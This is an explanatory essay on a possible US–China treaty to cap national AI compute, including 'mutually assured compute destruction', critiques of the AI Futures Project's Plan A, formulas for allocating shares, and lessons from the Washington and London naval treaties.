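The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China agree in advance to a mutual threat, "mutually assured compute destruction". Each would be able to destroy or disable the other's declared compute, but would expect to lose its own in return. Plan A's Mongolian data centres and encrypted messages from China are meant to make this possible. The name comes from nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because it could not survive the retaliation.

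The threat would make hiding a small number of chips a bad risk. If China declared 15 units and hid 0.2, it would put 75 units at risk for every one it had hidden. But hidden chips would survive the destruction of the declared ones. If China had hidden 3 units and the two powers destroyed each other's declared stock, the United States would have nothing left and China would have 3 of the world's remaining 13 units, or 23%. Hidden chips would be worth most after someone had carried out the threat, so the arrangement would still need good inspections.

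The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that either side could use the threat for purposes unrelated to dangerous AI. China might calculate that its economy depended less on AI chips than America's, and destroy both countries' compute to gain a relative advantage. In the world of 100 units, the United States would lose 75 units and China only 15. The Chinese government might fear that an unstable American president would carry out the threat over an unrelated quarrel.

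In the discussion that followed, the critic added that the signs of a violation would be ambiguous. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side knows that the other's radar can detect a missile launch. The evidence of a dangerous advance in AI might come from a panel of experts who disagreed. A government that expected such confusion would think its rival less likely to use the threat against dangerous AI and more likely to use it for something else.

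One of the plan's authors, from the AI Futures Project, replied to the original critique before the critic raised the point about ambiguous signs, so the reply does not address it. The author defended the plan as a whole, arguing that public research combined with the threat of destruction would be a significant improvement on the present situation, and offered to adopt a better international structure if someone could suggest one that worked. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the plan is incomplete, but it gives neither government a reason to believe that the other would use the threat only as intended.

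The danger of acting on a false alarm is considerable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a country is cheating, and a test catches 90% of cheats but also wrongly flags 10% of honest countries. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false. If a second, independent test with the same accuracy also raised an alarm, the chance that the country was cheating would rise to 81%. That might justify an urgent inspection or a halt in chip sales, but it would hardly justify destroying much of a country's economy. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over suspected hidden weapons programmes, and investigators later found no stockpiles.

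A share cap would make violations less ambiguous, because inspectors could count chips rather than rely on a forecast of what a model might do. A state would find it hard to give an innocent explanation for an undeclared data centre full of AI chips. A calculated share slightly above the limit would be much weaker evidence of a violation, since a late count or another country's false declaration could have caused it.

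Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action taken through the verification system. If the action were a halt in chip sales, this requirement would protect a country from a rival's false accusation, and the delay would do little harm. The requirement is a poor fit for mutually assured compute destruction. If the United States needed other governments' approval before it could disable Chinese compute, China might expect to talk one of them into refusing. If each side could act alone, the threat would be more believable, but there would also be more reason to fear that a reckless leader might carry it out.

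## Whether rival states would accept fixed shares and keep to them

Governments have to agree on each country's share of compute before inspectors can check it. The country with the most compute will want to keep today's ratio. A rival that has fallen behind will want parity, and countries with almost no compute will want a guaranteed minimum. Shares add up to 100%, so every percentage point one country gains has to come from another.

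A government will sign only if it expects to do better with the treaty than without it. Suppose that without a treaty the United States expects to keep 72% of the world's compute and China 10%. Suppose also that both governments think an unrestrained race has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that makes everyone's compute worthless, and that a treaty would cut the chance to 5%. If each percentage point of compute is worth the same, the United States gains from any treaty that leaves it at least 61%, because a 95% chance of 61 points is worth slightly more than an 80% chance of 72. China gains from anything above about 8.4%. Together these minimum shares take up about 69 of the 82 points the two countries would hold without a treaty, which leaves roughly 13 points to bargain over.

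Those 13 points can disappear if a country is optimistic about the share it could reach on its own. If China expects to reach 40% without a treaty, it will want at least 34% from one. Added to the American 61%, that makes 95%, far more than the two countries have. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead of its rival will also care a lot about the difference between 51% and 49%, and will give up less than these figures suggest.

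### Four ways to divide the total

The table applies four possible formulas to the United States, China and India. The American and Chinese holdings are Epoch AI's figures from October 2026, and India's is a rough guess. The other rows use approximate United Nations and International Monetary Fund figures for population and output.

| Basis for shares | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
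| Current holdings | 72% | 10% | About 1% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 18% |
| Economic output at market exchange rates | 26% | 17% | 3.5% |
| Equal shares for all 193 UN members | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Shares based on **current holdings** would be the easiest for the United States to accept, and nobody would have to switch off any chips. But this formula rewards whoever buys the most before the counting date, so starting talks could set off a rush to buy chips. Negotiators could avoid this by choosing a date that had already passed.

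Dividing computing power by population gives every person an equal claim. India would get 18 times its present share, but would lack the power stations and data centres to use most of it. It could lease its unused quota to American companies, but then India would earn money while the computing power stayed under American control. Whether a population formula spreads computing power therefore depends on whether countries may trade their quotas, and whether leased chips count towards the share of the country that leases them out or the one that uses them.

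Economic output is a better guide to how much compute a country can pay for and use. Negotiators would still have to agree on how to measure it, because the choice between two standard statistics would decide whether the United States or China got the larger share. Adjusting for differences in prices between countries would lower the American share to about 15% and raise China's to 20% and India's to about 9%.

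**Equal shares** would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as much compute as India. All three countries in the table would lose share under this formula, so it is unlikely to be adopted. China might prefer an equal split between the two leading powers. Each would then have 41%, half of their combined 82%, and India would gain nothing.

A formula can also combine several bases. The IMF calculates members' quotas from a formula that gives output half the weight and divides the rest among trade openness, economic variability and reserves. An average of current holdings and output at market exchange rates would give the United States 49%, China 13.5% and India a little over 2%. Alternatively, a treaty could begin with current holdings and move to output over ten years, which would lower the American share by 4.6 percentage points a year. China would then have to trust successive American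 presidents to keep making the cuts.

Guaranteeing small countries a minimum share would only slightly reduce the shares of the two leading powers. If each of 190 other countries were guaranteed 0.1% of the world's compute, the guarantees would total 19%, and countries other than the United States and China already have 18%. Most of the reduction would come from countries such as Japan and Germany, which have much more than 0.1%.

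Rapid growth makes all of these changes easier. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold in a year and all the new chips went to other countries, the American share would fall from 72% to 29% without the United States giving up any hardware. But American companies would have to stop buying chips for a year, and other countries would have to buy 30 million H100-equivalents, on top of the 20 million that existed worldwide in late 2025. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, that would cost more than $900 billion.

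### Plan A as a bargain

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would put a common limit on what American and Chinese models can do, so it does not need a formula for dividing compute. Its critics still raised the same problem of relative power in July 2026. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a shared fear of uncontrolled AI does not produce a bargain both governments would accept. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. These concessions would attract China, but they are also the ones the United States is most likely to refuse. China would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment.

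The plan's authors are not confident either. Friedman reports that individual authors put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%, and that their own analysis found about a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. These figures imply a 2% to 8% chance that the deal happens and avoids both outcomes for a decade. Low odds do not refute the plan, which its authors present as a recommendation, but they make it important to have a less ambitious fallback.

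Friedman also doubts that Chinese leaders will want the deal once they understand the danger. They might still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners inspect. Recent chip sales fit this view. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary on a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200. American rules now allow China to buy the chip, but Chinese companies are trying to develop their own.

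A US president could not carry out Plan A alone. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending and legislation, courts hear claims over property, and a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands also have bargaining power because the chip industry depends on them. A treaty on fixed shares would face the same obstacles and would also have to take something measurable away from the companies.

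**Settling disputes.** The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, posted on the forum LessWrong, focuses on an episode in the scenario set in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on models that learn on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, while American ones want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. The critic objects that governments sign agreements to narrow what they have to fight over, and gives the World Trade Organization's dispute system as an example. Any procedure that Washington liked would probably be unacceptable to Beijing, and vice versa.

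One of the plan's authors replied that handling disputes case by case would be better than having no agreement. The trade example supports the critic less than it appears to, because the United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body since 2017, and the body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A written procedure still needs the continuing support of the strongest members. Fixed shares would leave less to argue about than a judgement on whether a new kind of model is safe, but governments would still need someone to rule on how to convert different chips into a common unit and which country each chip belongs to.

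Plan A assumes China will join because it expects to fall further behind in AI. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and is unsure whether that lead will grow. China already leads in electricity generation, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies, so its leaders may not believe they need one of the most intrusive agreements in history.

The AI Futures Project author conceded that if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the argument that it would want a deal would be much weaker. But the author argued that the United States would then have more reason to want one, because the side falling behind usually does, and the critic accepted this.

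The reply is persuasive about each government separately, but a treaty needs both to agree at the same time. A country has little reason to sign if it has a comfortable lead or is confident of catching up. The best time for a deal may be when neither government knows who will be ahead in two years. But in September 2026, according to KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*, President Trump put the American lead at a year or more and said, "I'm not looking to open it up."

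Voters might also object to how the plan would monitor computing. The critic describes three worldwide caps on running models, depending on how much privacy users get: 100,000 H100-equivalents with a guarantee that nobody keeps users' data, 100 million with a partial guarantee, and 100 billion with none. Nearly all AI use would therefore be open to inspection. The author answered that the plan would still work with a much larger private portion. A share cap would avoid this objection because inspectors can check it by counting chips.

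Friedman would begin with narrow duties, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and outside arbitrators. Early steps might include crisis hotlines, common tests for specific catastrophic abilities and inspections of declared civilian data centres. The two governments are more likely to sign an agreement of this kind, but hotlines do not change who holds the chips, and the American lead could grow a lot while the governments learned to trust each other.

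### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

Rival powers have agreed to unequal fixed shares of a major weapon before. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each, a third of the American limit.

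Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington Naval Conference in 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American warships, half of them still under construction. The United States could have outbuilt every other country, but the naval arms race was expensive and Congress was reluctant to keep paying for it.

Japan had wanted a fleet with 70% of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams, so Hughes knew it would settle for 60%. In return for Japan accepting the lower figure, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The United States had two oceans to defend and Japan had only one, so a smaller Japanese fleet could still be stronger near Japan.

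The Washington treaty limited cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns each, but it did not limit any country's total cruiser tonnage. The navies were soon competing to build cruisers of exactly that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this competition because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruiser limits. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set totals for American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept these totals.

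| Type of ship (year of treaty) | United States, tons | Britain, tons | Japan, tons | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
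| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Across the four ship types added in 1930, Japan got almost exactly the 70% it had wanted eight years earlier, but many Japanese naval officers were furious about the limit on heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had pushed the treaty through against the naval staff's objections. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year.

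In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. In January 1936 it walked out of another conference in London after the other powers refused to give it an equal limit. The limits of 1922 and 1930 lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of nearly twice the 35,000 tons that the Washington treaty had allowed.

The treaties succeeded in keeping the number of battleships down for well over a decade, but Japan did not come to see 60% as fair. One Japanese government accepted the ratio when it valued good relations and lower spending, and a later one rejected it. China might similarly accept a third of the American total today in exchange for an end to chip controls, then demand parity ten years later.

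### How far the naval comparison holds

Like battleships, large AI data centres are expensive, hard to hide and fairly easy to count. A compute treaty would have to define an H100-equivalent as a common unit, much as naval negotiators defined a ship's standard displacement as its weight ready for sea but without fuel.

Countries would probably compete in whatever a treaty left unlimited, as they did with cruisers. If the treaty counted only chips above a certain speed, every country would have a reason to buy large numbers of chips just below it. Counting all AI chips would close that gap, but governments could still compete through better algorithms, which no count of hardware would show.

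The largest difference between compute and warships is how fast the stock can grow. The *Yamato* took about four years to build, so other navies had time to react after Japan left the naval treaties. A country with three-fifths of the leader's compute could reach the leader's present total in under seven months if its stock grew 2.5-fold a year. A long notice period would therefore be even more important for compute than for ships, although a country planning to leave could use it to prepare factories and power stations.

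AI chips have civilian uses that battleships did not, which changes the politics of limiting them. Governments owned every battleship, and battleships earned no money, so the naval treaties saved taxpayers a great deal. Companies own most AI chips and sell what the chips produce, so a limit would reduce their income and they would lobby against it. It would also affect hospitals, banks and ordinary users.

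Japan could accept a smaller fleet because the Americans would have had to cross an ocean to fight it. Distance gives no similar protection to a state with less compute, because a model running in Virginia can attack a computer in Shanghai almost instantly. Negotiators would have to offer something else to make a smaller share acceptable, such as guaranteed chip supplies or access to the best models.

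### Diplomacy in December 2026

No agreement or official proposal now under discussion is known to limit how much compute a country may hold. The closest industry leaders have come is a call for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed such a call within nine hours of each other in September 2026.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then described a series of possible international agreements, from the easiest to the hardest. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, summarise them:

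- Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
- They could agree to test models before release.
- They could set a "speed limit" on models that develop improved versions of themselves.
- They could substantially slow AI development as a whole, or pause it.

Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each country its deterrent. The comparison would fit national compute shares better, because those treaties set numerical limits on weapons. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objected that a handful of laboratories from one country would decide how fast everyone may go. Countries with little compute could make the same complaint about shares that the United States and China negotiated alone.

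Talks between the American and Chinese leaders have produced only modest results. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the meeting produced no major breakthroughs. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump had already ruled out slowing down, telling reporters after the summit that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes", as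 KSL reports.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The talks did not bring their general positions much closer. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. The United States was also still limiting China's compute unilaterally, having tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the meeting.

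Wider initiatives do not limit compute either. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States and China did not. The Next Web describes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no common limits on risk. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera's account mentions no ceiling on compute and no national shares.

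OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, is the most relevant to numerical limits. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories' scores are hard to compare.

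Faisal notes that the proposal gives no figure for the first threshold, no timetable and no means of enforcement. Even with all three, it would have the same weakness as a ceiling on training runs, because the country with more chips could still run more copies of a model.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Washington planned to press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the British prime minister wants to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to broker a global agreement. If Burnham's agreement included fixed shares, governments would need a body to count the chips and settle disputes, and Washington would have to drop its objection to creating one.
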